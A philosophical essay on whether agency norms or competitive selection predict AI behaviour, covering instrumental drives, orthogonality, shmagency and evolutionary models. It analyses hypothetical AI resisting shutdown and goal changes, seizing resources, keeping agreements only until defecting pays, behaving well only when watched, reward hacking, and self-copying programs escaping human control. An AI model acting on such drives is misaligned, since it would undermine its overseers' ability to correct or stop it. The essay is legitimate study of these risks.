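In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that ideal reasoners would all come to want the same things by arguing about ethics. He now thinks this argument fails, and he illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. One is a utilitarian and the other is not, but each has a thoroughly coherent set of beliefs and desires and has found grounds for rejecting the other's premises. Nobody can say which of them started from better premises without already assuming which desires are correct. Smith therefore returns to the nature of agency,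 and claims that it subjects all reflective agents to moral requirements, including powerful, selfish people who don't need to cooperate with anyone. Sharks and kangaroos are agents too, but he thinks they have no such obligations because they can't think of themselves as open to criticism. Neither would a chess robot, unless it could think of itself that way.

### Which aims come close to the drives

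Smith's ideal agent and Omohundro's chess robot would both take care of their abilities, but they treat their goals differently. One of Smith's examples of a less-than-ideal agent is someone who wants a thing to happen later, whether or not she will still want it then, and who lays traps for her future self in case she changes her mind. The robot does much the same when it resists the checkers update. Survival is usually just a means in Street's theory, whereas Smith's ideal agent wants to remain able to know and act as an end in itself, as an agent might if selection had turned a drive into a final goal.

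| Constitutive aim | Survival | Resources | Other agents | How close to the drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on laws for all rational beings (Korsgaard) | A condition of acting, but not to be secured by any means whatever | Means to ends that respect others | Their reasons count as reasons for oneself | Shares the rule about means and ends, but limits how agents may follow it |
| Overcoming resistance (Katsafanas) | Needed for further challenges, though danger may be part of the appeal | Useful for attempting harder things, but they can make things too easy | Strong rivals are worth having, and only the agent's other values protect the weak | Further than the word "power" suggests, because efficiency reduces resistance |
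| Coherence among one's values (Street) | A means to most ends | A means to many ends | They matter if the agent values them or needs them | Closest, since both rely on means and ends and leave the ends open |
| Helping and not interfering (Smith) | A final desire to keep one's abilities | Means to keeping one's own and others' abilities | Their abilities matter as one's own do | Close on survival and learning, but opposed on guarding one's goals and on treating others as mere means |

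## Whether a norm of agency predicts what agents do

If a road has a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour and drivers average 58, the two figures don't conflict, because the limit is a standard drivers are supposed to meet, whether or not they do. Korsgaard, Katsafanas and Smith argue about a similar kind of standard for agents. Predicting how agents will behave requires evidence of their regular behaviour, like a survey of drivers' speeds.

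### From a norm to a forecast

A driver who ignores the speed limit is still a driver, but Ferrero (2009) explains in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that, for constitutivists, a systematic failure to be guided by the norms of agency amounts to a loss of agency. On this view, it is true by definition that no agent systematically ignores those norms, so the claim doesn't help us predict whether a particular machine will follow them. If a machine plans well for years and never gives anyone else's reasons any weight, a Kantian can say that it isn't an agent, but this won't make the people who have to live with it any better off.

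Predicting what agents will do requires a further premise about how well they meet the norm. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to take something from a weak neighbour in complete safety, and the norm requires it to hold back each time. On 30 of those occasions it would hold back anyway, because it doesn't want what the neighbour has. It will hold back 30 times if it never acts on the norm, about 65 times if it acts on the norm on a random half of all occasions, and all 100 times if it always does, though the norm could be equally valid in all three cases.

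The drives thesis also needs a premise linking what an agent has reason to do with what it does, because an agent can overlook a useful means or fail to use it. Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons and so to act on them. Suppose a machine notices 60 per cent of its worthwhile chances to gain resources and acts on 90 per cent of those it notices, so that it takes 54 per cent of all such chances. A more intelligent successor that notices 95 per cent, and is just as likely to act on those it notices, would take about 86 per cent.

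This premise can fail. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. Thorstad objects that an agent may see a reason to gather resources but have a better reason not to. Even if an observer could predict that a superintelligence would pursue resources, they might not be able to predict how, because it might use methods that nobody else has thought of.

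Still, supporters of the drives thesis have an advantage here. Intelligence, as Bostrom uses the word, is largely skill at finding means to ends, so a more intelligent agent is by definition better at seeing what would serve its goals. That skill does not by definition involve respect for others, so a Kantian who predicts that capable agents will be respectful needs an argument or evidence for the connection.

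### Whether something could act without the aim

One could argue that a being without the constitutive aim couldn't do much. The dispute over Enoch's shmagents bears on this, though it is mainly about what gives norms their authority.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains Enoch's objection with a chess match in a building that is about to collapse. The rules and aim of chess may make it correct to advance a rook, but the player should leave the building. The correct chess move matters to her only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the same is true of the norms of agency. A shmagent can admit that all agents are committed to morality and say it is happy not being an agent. To show that it is missing something, a constitutivist would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and that reason couldn't come from the norms of agency without begging the question.

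Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, is *inescapable*. Someone who gives up chess for cards is still acting, as is someone wondering whether to give up everything she does. She cannot suspend her agency while she decides whether to be an agent, because asking for reasons and weighing them is what agents do. A shmagent who argues with philosophers is therefore already exercising agency. A being that was truly indifferent to reasons could exist, but Enoch's objection would matter no more coming from it than from a parrot.

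Even if Ferrero is right that nobody can argue their way out of the norms of agency, people may not obey them, and he accepts that some agents are weak-willed, reluctant or badly defective. It can be hard to tell who these agents are. In one of his examples, someone forced to play chess at gunpoint might make the same moves as a keen player while waiting for a chance to cheat or leave. Ferrero uses the case to argue that pretending to play is itself a real action. It also shows the risk of forecasting from good behaviour, since the player's moves under threat are poor evidence of what she will do once the threat is removed.

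Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability, because people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. You can't deliberately stop being an agent without first doing something as an agent, but that doesn't make agency inescapable, any more than an office is inescapable because you have to do something in it before you can leave. His reply to someone who asks for a reason to be an agent depends on whether the asker is one. If so, the norm of agency determines the answer, which may be to stop being an agent by taking a nap or jumping on a grenade. If not, the asker can't act for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reasons it has to become an agent, just as a sleeping person doesn't wake up for a reason.

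If the constitutive norm can require an agent to end its own agency, as this defence of its authority allows, then constitutivists can't assume that agents who follow the norm will generally try to survive. How often they would try depends on what the norm is and on the situations they meet.

A constitutivist could also grant that the shmagent's question makes sense but deny that Ann's reasons depend on the answer. If being an agent gives Ann a reason to keep her promise, she has that reason whether or not she also has a reason to be an agent. This seems the simplest way to answer Enoch, though constitutivists must still explain how the nature of agency gives her the reason. But this answer is only about where Ann's reason comes from, and she could have the reason and still break every promise she makes.

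Ferrero and Silverstein each make a claim that bears on behaviour. Enoch describes shmagents as very similar to agents. Ferrero answers that we have no reason to expect this, and that a being indifferent to the standards of agency would pass for an agent for long only in extraordinary circumstances. Silverstein thinks a shmagent would at best resemble what Harry Frankfurt called a *wanton*, a creature with no identity apart from its desires.

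How strong these claims are depends on the constitutive aim. If it includes respect for others, the claims imply that a machine with no respect for anyone couldn't keep planning, bargaining and reflecting for long. A working version of Omohundro's chess robot would refute this. If the aim is only to respond to reasons of some kind, the claims are much more plausible, but the robot might then qualify as an agent and be no less ruthless.

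Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, accepts that agents can't argue their way out of agency, but renews the objection by imagining intelligent, well-informed Martians who were never agents. They decide what to do by weighing the facts they take to favour an option. Their behaviour comes from beliefs and desires, and nothing in their psychology corresponds to willing a maxim as a universal law. On Korsgaard's theory, they aren't agents and so have no reasons for action. Leffler thinks they plainly seem to have reasons, and that they could sensibly ask whether to become agents, since different norms would then apply to them. If so, constitutivists have explained at most some of the reasons there are.

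Korsgaard might say that Leffler's Martians have reasons of another kind, as she thinks animals act on principles of another kind. Leffler finds this reply disingenuous, because he can make his Martians as much like us as the case requires. This works against a theory of reasons, but stipulating such beings doesn't show whether they would stay unified as agents. Perhaps long-term planning requires more self-government than beliefs and desires can provide.

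The Martians resemble the agents Omohundro describes. If a lineage of Martians copied itself faster than its neighbours, Martians would fill the population, whether or not they met Korsgaard's standard for agency. A Kantian who denies that they are agents can still claim that the moral law binds all agents, but can no longer use that claim to predict what most of that population will do.

### Whether a clever enough machine would be good

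Moral rationalists, who hold that morality is a requirement of reason, might try to supply the missing premise by arguing that better reasoners will be better at meeting that requirement. But Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality. On his account, a faultless planner could lack "some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper" and still be very powerful.

Powerful planners without moral understanding might still be rare. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that planning ability and moral understanding tend to develop together. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to make a machine highly intelligent without also giving it a good grasp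 of morality.

Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and correctly answer every question about what it ought to do, while wanting nothing but paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but would have no more motive to change it than the chess robot has to take up checkers. The reply shows that Railton's evidence of moral learning is not evidence of moral motivation, unless learning morality also tends to make an agent care about it. In people it often seems to, which is partly why psychopaths are striking.

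Olle Häggström has set out another argument that intelligence leads to goodness, which Dung also examines. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that they can be known, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. The third assumption is called *moral internalism*. On these assumptions, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

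Dung argues that internalism doesn't have this consequence, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. An internalist will say that the machine never sincerely judged that killing was wrong. Dung doesn't find this reassuring. Much like the Kantian who says that a ruthless planner isn't an agent, the internalist changes the description of the machine without giving a reason to expect it to stop.

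Some evidence also comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify. Dung points out that designers can train systems to do well on more or less any such reward, including foolish ones. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. This suggests that skill and goals can vary separately, at least in games. But the reward may not be a system's goal, because the system might learn to pursue something that only correlated with the reward during training. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce a system that can handle many complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, general ability would limit which goals a system could have.

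### Goals that change with understanding

Dung assumes that a machine that wants paperclips will judge any change of goal by how many paperclips would result. Totschnig (2020) rejects this assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI*. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, but Kant used the word for the ability to give oneself a law. Totschnig argues that a machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense and might well change its final goal as it learned about the world.

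When someone seems to change her final goal, such as a woman who gives up politics to devote herself to her family, defenders of fixed goals say she never had a single final goal. Evolution and society left her with a jumble of motives, and a different one became the strongest. Totschnig thinks this explanation is sometimes right but incomplete. He thinks the argument for fixed goals wrongly treats an agent's final goal as entirely separate from its beliefs, when goals depend on beliefs for both their meaning and their validity.

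To show that meaning depends on belief, he uses the example of the machine that makes paperclips. Suppose it has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it, and must decide whether a bent piece of wire that nobody can use is still a paperclip. Validity might also depend on belief. For example, a woman who has devoted her life to finding Atlantis is likely to stop looking if she becomes convinced that the city never existed.

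Bostrom can accept the point about meaning, since he notes that an agent whose basic picture of the world changes may rewrite its goal to fit, which is a way of keeping the goal. But a goal can have several reasonable translations, and the old version may not determine which is correct. Two copies of one machine could learn the same facts and end up wanting different things without either having decided to change. To that extent, goals may be less stable than the drives thesis suggests.

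The Atlantis case is harder to apply to a maximiser. If a machine cared only about finding the city, it would conclude that every plan was equally useless and have no motive to seek a new goal. The woman finds something else to do because she already cares about other things, or because people dislike having no purpose. Totschnig's argument is therefore stronger for machines with minds like ours than for Omohundro's robot. The Ethics Blog (2022) complains that he, like the people he criticises, projects a human self-image onto AI.

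Experiments could help to settle part of this dispute. Totschnig cites the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that the tendency to change goals may increase with intelligence. If stronger versions of a system gave up their final goals more readily than weaker ones, even when they could easily have kept them, that would count against the drives thesis. It wouldn't yet support Kant's view, because a machine that changes its goals might just as well lose respect for human beings as gain it. Totschnig asks how confident we can be that a law a machine gave itself would include such respect. A Kantian would need evidence that machines with very different starting goals tended to revise them towards respect.

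### Predictions to be tested

The drives thesis predicts something about selected descendants only with the added assumption that they are good at seeing their instrumental reasons and usually act on them. Korsgaard's theory likewise needs the assumption that agents mostly meet the moral standard she describes, and that they don't meet it less often as they become more capable. She can reject this assumption, but her theory would then be compatible with any behaviour, because it would set a standard without predicting whether agents meet it.

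It is hard to tell whether agents of equal power trade out of respect or only for gain until one of them weakens. In the earlier example, an agent gains 100 by trading, gains 150 by successful seizure, and loses 200 by failed seizure. If p is the chance of success, seizure has an expected value of 350p − 200. A purely instrumental agent therefore stops trading once p passes about 86 per cent, while an agent that respected its neighbour would still trade at 99 per cent. Bostrom expects a similar sudden change from any machine that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal.

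A more direct test is how machines treat agents that have nothing to offer them. One considerate machine would prove little, because its builders might have made concern for others one of its final goals, or copied a human mind that already had it. Korsgaard's theory would gain support if agents with very different goals and origins showed restraint, and continued to when they had good reason to think nobody was watching.

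| | Expected if the drives thesis holds | Would count against the drives thesis | Expected if agents mostly meet Korsgaard's standard | Would count against that expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Agents with unfinished goals avoid shutdown, or make sure that something with the same goals carries on | Many capable agents accept a shutdown that they could cheaply avoid and that sets back their goals | Agents protect themselves only in ways that respect others | Agents commonly save themselves at the expense of others who pose no threat |
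| Resources | Agents gather more for as long as it serves their goals better than the alternatives | Many agents stop early, although more would help them and cost little | Agents gather resources but leave others what they need to act | Agents usually take what others need when it is safe to do so |
| Goal stability | Agents resist changes to their final goals unless a change serves those goals | Capable agents often give up final goals that they could easily have kept | Agents reconsider their goals and drop those that conflict with respect for others | Goals stay fixed despite such conflicts, or change without moving towards respect |
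| Agents of equal power | Agents trade and keep agreements, then break them once that is safe and pays better | Agents with very different goals keep agreements after breaking them has become safe and profitable | Agents keep fair agreements even after the other side weakens | Agreements regularly end when one side can safely break them |
| Agents with nothing to offer | Agents ignore them or take what they have, unless a final goal includes concern for them | Agents with very different goals spare them at some cost to themselves | Agents spare them, and sometimes help them, whatever their other goals | Agents commonly disregard them, and more capable agents do so more often |

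## What competitive selection does to the drives

Omohundro's explanation is that a machine avoids shutdown because it has worked out that it can't achieve its goal once switched off. A machine may also avoid shutdown because it belongs to a lineage with that habit, and most lineages without the habit have disappeared. The second explanation doesn't require agents to recognize their instrumental reasons and act on them, or to reason at all.

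Suppose 1,000 simple programs run on rented computers and must renew their leases every month to keep running. By accident, half were written so that they renew 99 per cent of the time and half so that they renew 90 per cent of the time. After 50 months, about 300 of the first group and about 3 of the second are still running. None of the programs has any concept of its own survival, but someone who looked only at the survivors would find that they renew their leases very reliably.

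The philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes these two routes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He finds it strange that people neglect selection, since it is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and works in computers as well as in living things. He thinks instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

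Selection can also change how common the drives are. In the earlier toy case, staying on was better for 45 per cent of goals, shutdown was better for 5 per cent, and the other half left the agent indifferent. Suppose 100 agents with this mix of goals face the same choice every month, and the indifferent ones toss a coin. The five that prefer shutdown shut down in the first month. After five months, only one or two of the indifferent agents remain, alongside the 45 that prefer to stay on. Gallow and Thorstad are right that many agents might not pursue what would help them survive, but few such agents remain after enough rounds.

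### How a means can become an end

The chess robot wants to stay on only so that it can play chess, and it would stop trying to stay on if doing so no longer helped. Competitive selection can produce agents that value survival for its own sake. Such an agent doesn't have to work out why survival is useful, and it keeps trying to survive after its task is finished.

Many human wants evolved because they led to offspring, but people don't usually have them for that reason. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and most men don't. Our ancestors left descendants because they wanted sex and looked after their children. Their descendants want these things for their own sake, and often use contraception when they have sex.

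The philosopher Nick Land uses this pattern to attack the orthogonality thesis. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Land concludes that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes.

Pollack finds the claim about origins plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Parental love may exist only because it once helped to spread genes, but a mother wants her daughter to be well whatever happens to the genes, and she will probably still want it after learning this history. Many different means can also become ends, so final goals could be as varied as music and revenge even if they all began as means.

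*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's case as a claim about competition. It accepts that a brilliant machine could want only paperclips and that intelligence doesn't have to bring kindness, but argues that a machine with such a narrow goal would probably lose to its rivals. The machine would have to keep translating the human-scale idea of a paperclip into whatever physics it discovered. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that would make it more competitive, while its rivals pursued general ability directly. Agents that want intelligence for its own sake should win, because intelligence improves every other means they have.

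*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* gives a simpler argument. An AI that doesn't make paperclips saves the resources it would have used to make them, so in time it displaces the AIs that do. The paper concludes that any initial goal given to an AI is unstable.

Both arguments need a distinction between wanting paperclips and making them. Making them uses steel and energy, while wanting them may take only a little memory and an occasional check that the goal still makes sense. A machine that plans to make all its paperclips at the end needs only the memory and the checks until then. Selection would therefore act strongly against using resources on a narrow goal early, and perhaps only weakly against having the goal.

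Another difficulty is that a machine might win once and then prevent any further competition. Land's defender replies that keeping control permanently would be a hard problem, since the winner would have to police its own descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. That gives the winner a reason to remain intelligent, but its final goal could still be to make paperclips. Either way, Land's argument doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it shows at most which agents become common, not which are possible.

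### Which drives selection favours

Omohundro's robot protects itself, but a lineage may do better if its members don't. Suppose one program makes one copy of itself each generation and keeps running, while another makes three copies, uses up its whole budget doing so, and shuts down. The first lineage doubles each generation and the second triples. After ten generations, one program of the first kind has become 1,024 and one of the second kind has become 59,049, so nearly all the programs belong to a lineage whose members accept shutdown. If someone threatened to delete one of them, its lack of resistance would be little evidence of how hard the lineage was to get rid of.

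Resources affect selection only when agents use them to grow. An agent that stores fuel and never burns it grows no faster than one that never collected it. In human populations, many advantages don't lead to more descendants. According to figures Bostrom cites, women with a university education have 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, while women in the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, have nine children on average.

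Software that copies itself could turn resources into growth much more directly. Bostrom thinks a population of uploaded minds (people whose brains a computer imitates in detail) could double in days or less, because a copy needs no childhood. Repeated doubling would soon outpace the supply of resources. Even if colonists spread in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of the time elapsed. Unless someone limited copying, average income would fall until nobody could afford to copy themselves often. The descendants favored by selection might then control enormous resources in total, but each would have hardly any to spare.

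Reasoning and selection differ most clearly in how they affect goal-content integrity. The chess robot resists the checkers update whether or not chess helps its lineage grow, but selection favours copying a goal faithfully only while the goal helps the lineage grow. For example, two lineages of trading programs might have the goal of owning as much of one company as possible. One lineage copies this goal exactly, while in the other, one copy in a hundred ends up with a different goal. As long as the company prospers, most of these variants do badly, and the exact copiers pull ahead. If the company goes bankrupt, the exact copiers are ruined, and the other lineage survives through a few of its variants.

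Bostrom expects advanced agents to be able to make copying errors negligible by using error-correcting codes and checking each copy before it runs. Goals could still change as agents learned, gained new abilities, or combined parts of different minds. Ruling this out might require banning experiments and keeping society fixed. Preventing change also takes resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, points out that agents who don't mind what their successors value can use those resources for other things.

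Even if every lineage copied its goals perfectly, some would still outgrow others. If a population started with 99 easygoing lineages and one that cared only about growth, the descendants of that one would gradually become the majority.

Self-improvement helps a lineage compete only if it gains more growth than it gives up. Suppose a lineage grows 10 per cent a generation and can give up one generation's growth for an upgrade that raises the rate to 10.5 per cent. It falls behind a similar lineage that doesn't upgrade, and takes about 22 generations to catch up. If the upgrade will be obsolete in ten generations, the lineage does better without it. A reader commenting on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* thinks cleverness might lose in this way. Ants are very successful without it, and huge numbers of small programs that replicate quickly and copy useful tricks from one another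 might beat a few brilliant ones. The reply is that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants can adapt.

Selection might also remove abilities that an agent can hire others to provide. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploaded minds stop doing their own arithmetic because they can buy time on a specialised module. Then they hire modules for language, and eventually for deciding how to live. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and get outcompeted. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom doesn't predict this, but he sees no good reason to be confident that minds like ours will remain the most efficient kind.

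### How selection treats risk

An agent can also disappear because it correctly maximises expected utility. Suppose agents can bet repeatedly at even money, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. An agent whose utility equals its final wealth maximises expected utility by staking everything in every round. After 20 rounds, it has about a one in 27,000 chance of having multiplied its wealth about a million times, and otherwise it has nothing. Its expected wealth is still about 38 times what it started with.

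An agent that stakes 20 per cent of its wealth in each round has a much lower expected wealth, about 2.2 times what it started with. But it never goes broke, and in the long run its wealth grows by about 2 per cent a round, which is the fastest growth any fixed fraction can give. Staking 40 per cent gives no long-run growth. After many rounds, nearly all the agents with any wealth will be cautious ones, although the reckless ones made no mistake by their own standards. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each new one equally, is liable to be reckless in this way.

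The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that if all investors save the same share of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth come to dominate the market, even over investors who are equally rational but have other preferences. Maximising the expected logarithm produces the cautious strategy in the betting example. An investor who spends more each year also loses ground to an equally skilled one who spends less, so selection affects what agents want as well as how well they pursue it. Blume and Easley later found that when investors choose how much to save and can insure against every risk, patience and accurate beliefs determine who survives, and attitudes to risk make no difference in the long run.

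Copying complicates this further. Suppose each winner splits its doubled wealth between two copies, which then bet separately. A lineage of 1,000 agents that stake everything loses about 400 of them in a round and turns the other 600 into 1,200, so it grows by about 20 per cent. If its members staked only a fifth of their wealth, it would grow by 4 per cent. But if all the copies depend on the same bet, for instance because their software shares a flaw, staking everything soon wipes out the lineage. Selection would therefore favour copies that risked their own survival but not that of the whole lineage.

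### What restraint costs

An agent that respects its neighbours gives up some chances to gain at their expense. Suppose this slows a lineage's growth to 9 per cent a generation, while a less scrupulous lineage of the same initial size grows by 10 per cent. After 1,000 generations, the less scrupulous lineage is about 9,250 times as large as the restrained one.

Suppose instead that restraint reduces the lineage's wealth by a tenth only once, and that both lineages grow equally fast from then on. The restrained lineage then keeps 47 per cent of the total indefinitely. If it loses a tenth every 100 generations, its share after 1,000 generations is about 26 per cent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often restraint causes a loss. These figures leave out anything the restrained lineage might gain through cooperation.

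The restrained lineage might still have plenty of resources. Bostrom distinguishes agents that lose their resources and die out from agents whose numbers hold up but whose share of the population keeps shrinking. If there is room for everyone, a lineage that grows by 9 per cent loses only its share. But Bostrom doubts that slower-growing agents could protect their property from much larger rivals forever. Even if they could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

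Bostrom worries about enjoyment for the same reason. People enjoy jokes, music and friendship because of abilities that helped their ancestors, and in a future economy the fittest workers might do nothing but dull, repetitive work. Such pleasures might survive as a way of showing off, much as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy. But he points out that lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and that future agents might have auditors inspect their minds directly.

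### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman argues that agents who want to create good lives can expand first and create those lives later. He imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe from neighbouring stars. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy people, but they can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait until they have reached the most distant galaxies before making people happy.

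The Eudaimonians' probes need extra instructions to preserve the purpose of the expansion. Shulman guesses that these might add one part in a billion to the information each probe carries, and slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind, and a stray meteorite could easily make a bigger difference. Even this small gap would eventually be decisive if resources were endless, but the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies are within reach.

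Shulman's argument is a good answer to the claim that a paperclip-maker must lose to a machine that doesn't care about paperclips, because the paperclip-maker can also put off making them. The argument is weaker for Bostrom's hobbyists, who want to enjoy themselves now. The waiting agents must also keep their goal through a very long period in which it hardly affects what they do. Selection would not correct a copy that lost the goal during that time, so the agents would have to rely on error-correcting codes and their own self-control.

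Carlsmith calls the general form of the argument the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term he takes from Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for anyone else. A paperclip-maker and someone who wants to maximise happiness can acquire resources in the same ways and then use them differently.

Locusts could defeat this strategy if burning a whole galaxy let them reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Neither the paperclip-maker nor the friend of happiness wants to burn galaxies, so they could gain from agreeing to slow down. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they only want to consume resources quickly. Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse this problem with an arms race, in which everyone would prefer smaller arsenals and the remedy is coordination. If some agents prefer the race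 itself, agreement can't solve the problem, and others may have to stop them by force or prevent them from arising. How serious this is depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space, and Carlsmith is surprised at how confident some people are that defence is easier.

An agent can postpone making paperclips or happy people, but not respecting others. If respect forbids taking what a weak neighbour needs, it forbids this even in the first generation, when the resources would do most for growth. Carlsmith lists such constraints among the reasons the strategy-stealing assumption can fail, since one agent may be willing to lie and steal while another isn't. He also mentions agents who have to protect frail human beings, and agents who stop to ask whether what they are doing is wrong. Shulman's argument therefore helps Smith's ideal agent or Korsgaard's much less than it helps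 an agent that cares only about the eventual outcome. Such an agent could even take the neighbour's resources now, reasoning that the eventual happiness will make up for it.

### Who controls the copying

In all these examples, lineages compete freely, but people currently decide which AI systems to copy. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks expects competition to determine much of this selection anyway, and warns that competitive pressure may weaken safety measures. He also thinks evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour, although it sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants.

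Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The more that intelligent planners direct the process from above, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection and still be closer to domestication, in which breeders choose traits such as obedience and gentleness. Boudry and Friederich also argue that it isn't clear selfish systems would win even in a ruthless market.

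Boudry's favourite example is dogs. In his account, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. In an article for Human Progress, he points out that owners have selected against aggression, usually by killing dogs that attack people, or at least by not letting them breed. Pit bulls and rottweilers are aggressive because some breeders wanted them to be aggressive towards other animals, though not towards their owners.

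The pit bulls show a limit of this reply. A breeder may want an animal that is gentle with its owner and fierce with everyone else, and a company may want the same from a machine. The company has more reason to avoid systems that disobey it than systems that drive hard bargains with strangers or ruin a competitor. Domestication could then produce machines that are loyal to their owners and respect nobody else. Hendrycks would be wrong to expect these machines to be selfish, but they could still harm other people.

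Domestication also lasts only as long as breeders control reproduction. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* replies to researchers who, like him and Friederich, distinguish evolution under a breeder's control from evolution that has escaped it. These researchers warn that evolving AI might become dangerous long before it is as intelligent as a human. This is plausible, because the programs that renewed their leases needed no intelligence. A program that could pay for its own computers and copy itself without permission would be under the same kind of selection, whatever its makers had intended.

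Breeders also compete with one another. A developer who accepts slower growth to build more considerate machines is like the lineage that grows by 9 per cent. Customers might reward this choice, but if they don't, selection among developers will undo it. Bostrom makes the same point about societies. A country could tax agents that had given up everything but work and subsidise the rest, but it would produce less than countries that did neither. It might even drop the policy because it expected its rivals to overtake it.

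Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could keep evolution under control for long. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a world government, a very powerful machine, a permanent alliance, or a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. It would have no outside competitors to punish it for putting something ahead of growth, though it would still have to prevent any of its own members from outgrowing its control. Bostrom admits that it might also become an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove. Its values would depend on whoever set it up rather than on selection, and its founders could just as well be Locusts as Kantians.

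## When selection favours regard for other agents

The restrained lineage that grew by 9 per cent a generation fell behind because its restraint was a continual disadvantage with no compensating benefit. But an agent that others can safely deal with may get better deals, and sometimes restrained agents do best. In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2013) found that selection can even favour preferences with a recognisably Kantian component.

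### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

In their model, the members of a large population meet in pairs and play a game. Each acts on its own preferences, which nobody else can see, and types that earn higher material payoffs become more common. The preferences that stand out as stable belong to *homo moralis*, whose utility function is

u(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

Here x is the agent's own strategy, y is the other agent's, and π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The term π(x, x) is the payoff the agent would get if the other agent also played x. The weight k lies between 0 and 1. An agent with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff, and an agent with k = 1 chooses the strategy that would give the highest payoff if everyone chose it. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the idea to larger groups, where the agent judges a strategy as if each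 of the others would switch to it with probability k.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A selfish agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish agents end up with 1 each. *Homo moralis* also gives weight k to the payoff it would get if both agents acted as it does. Defecting against a cooperator pays 5 but would pay 1 if both defected, so its utility from defecting is 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k.

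| The other agent | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting | Cooperation is a best reply when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 5 − 4k | k is at least 1/2 |
| Defects | 3k | 1 | k is at least 1/3 |

An agent with k = 0.4 would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which is the reverse of fair play. These thresholds also assume that agents can't randomise. If they can, they cooperate some of the time once k passes 1/4, and every time only once k reaches 2/3.

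### Why the favoured weight depends on who meets whom

Assortativity, written σ (sigma), is how much more likely an agent is to meet its own type than it would be under random matching. If σ is 0 and a new type is very rare, its members almost never meet each other. If σ is 0.5, they meet each other about half the time, however rare they are.

Suppose a few defectors appear in a population of cooperators. A defector meets another defector with probability σ and gets 1, and otherwise meets a cooperator and gets 5, so its average payoff is 5 − 4σ. Cooperators nearly always meet each other and get 3, so defectors spread if σ is below 1/2 and die out if it is above. The defectors' average payoff has the same formula as the utility of defecting, with σ in place of k. When k equals σ, an agent that asks the Kantian question is in effect calculating what a rare lineage would earn by behaving differently.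 The agent would already have adopted any behaviour that earned more, so a newcomer can at best do equally well.

In the working paper for *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) prove this for a wide range of games. Agents meet in pairs, have no control over whom they meet, have the same strategies available, and play an equilibrium without knowing each other's preferences. Under these conditions, the type with k equal to σ resists any rare newcomer that behaves differently, as long as it has only one best reply to each strategy it might settle on. A type that reliably settles on some other behaviour will lose to a newcomer, provided newcomers committed to any possible strategy can arise.

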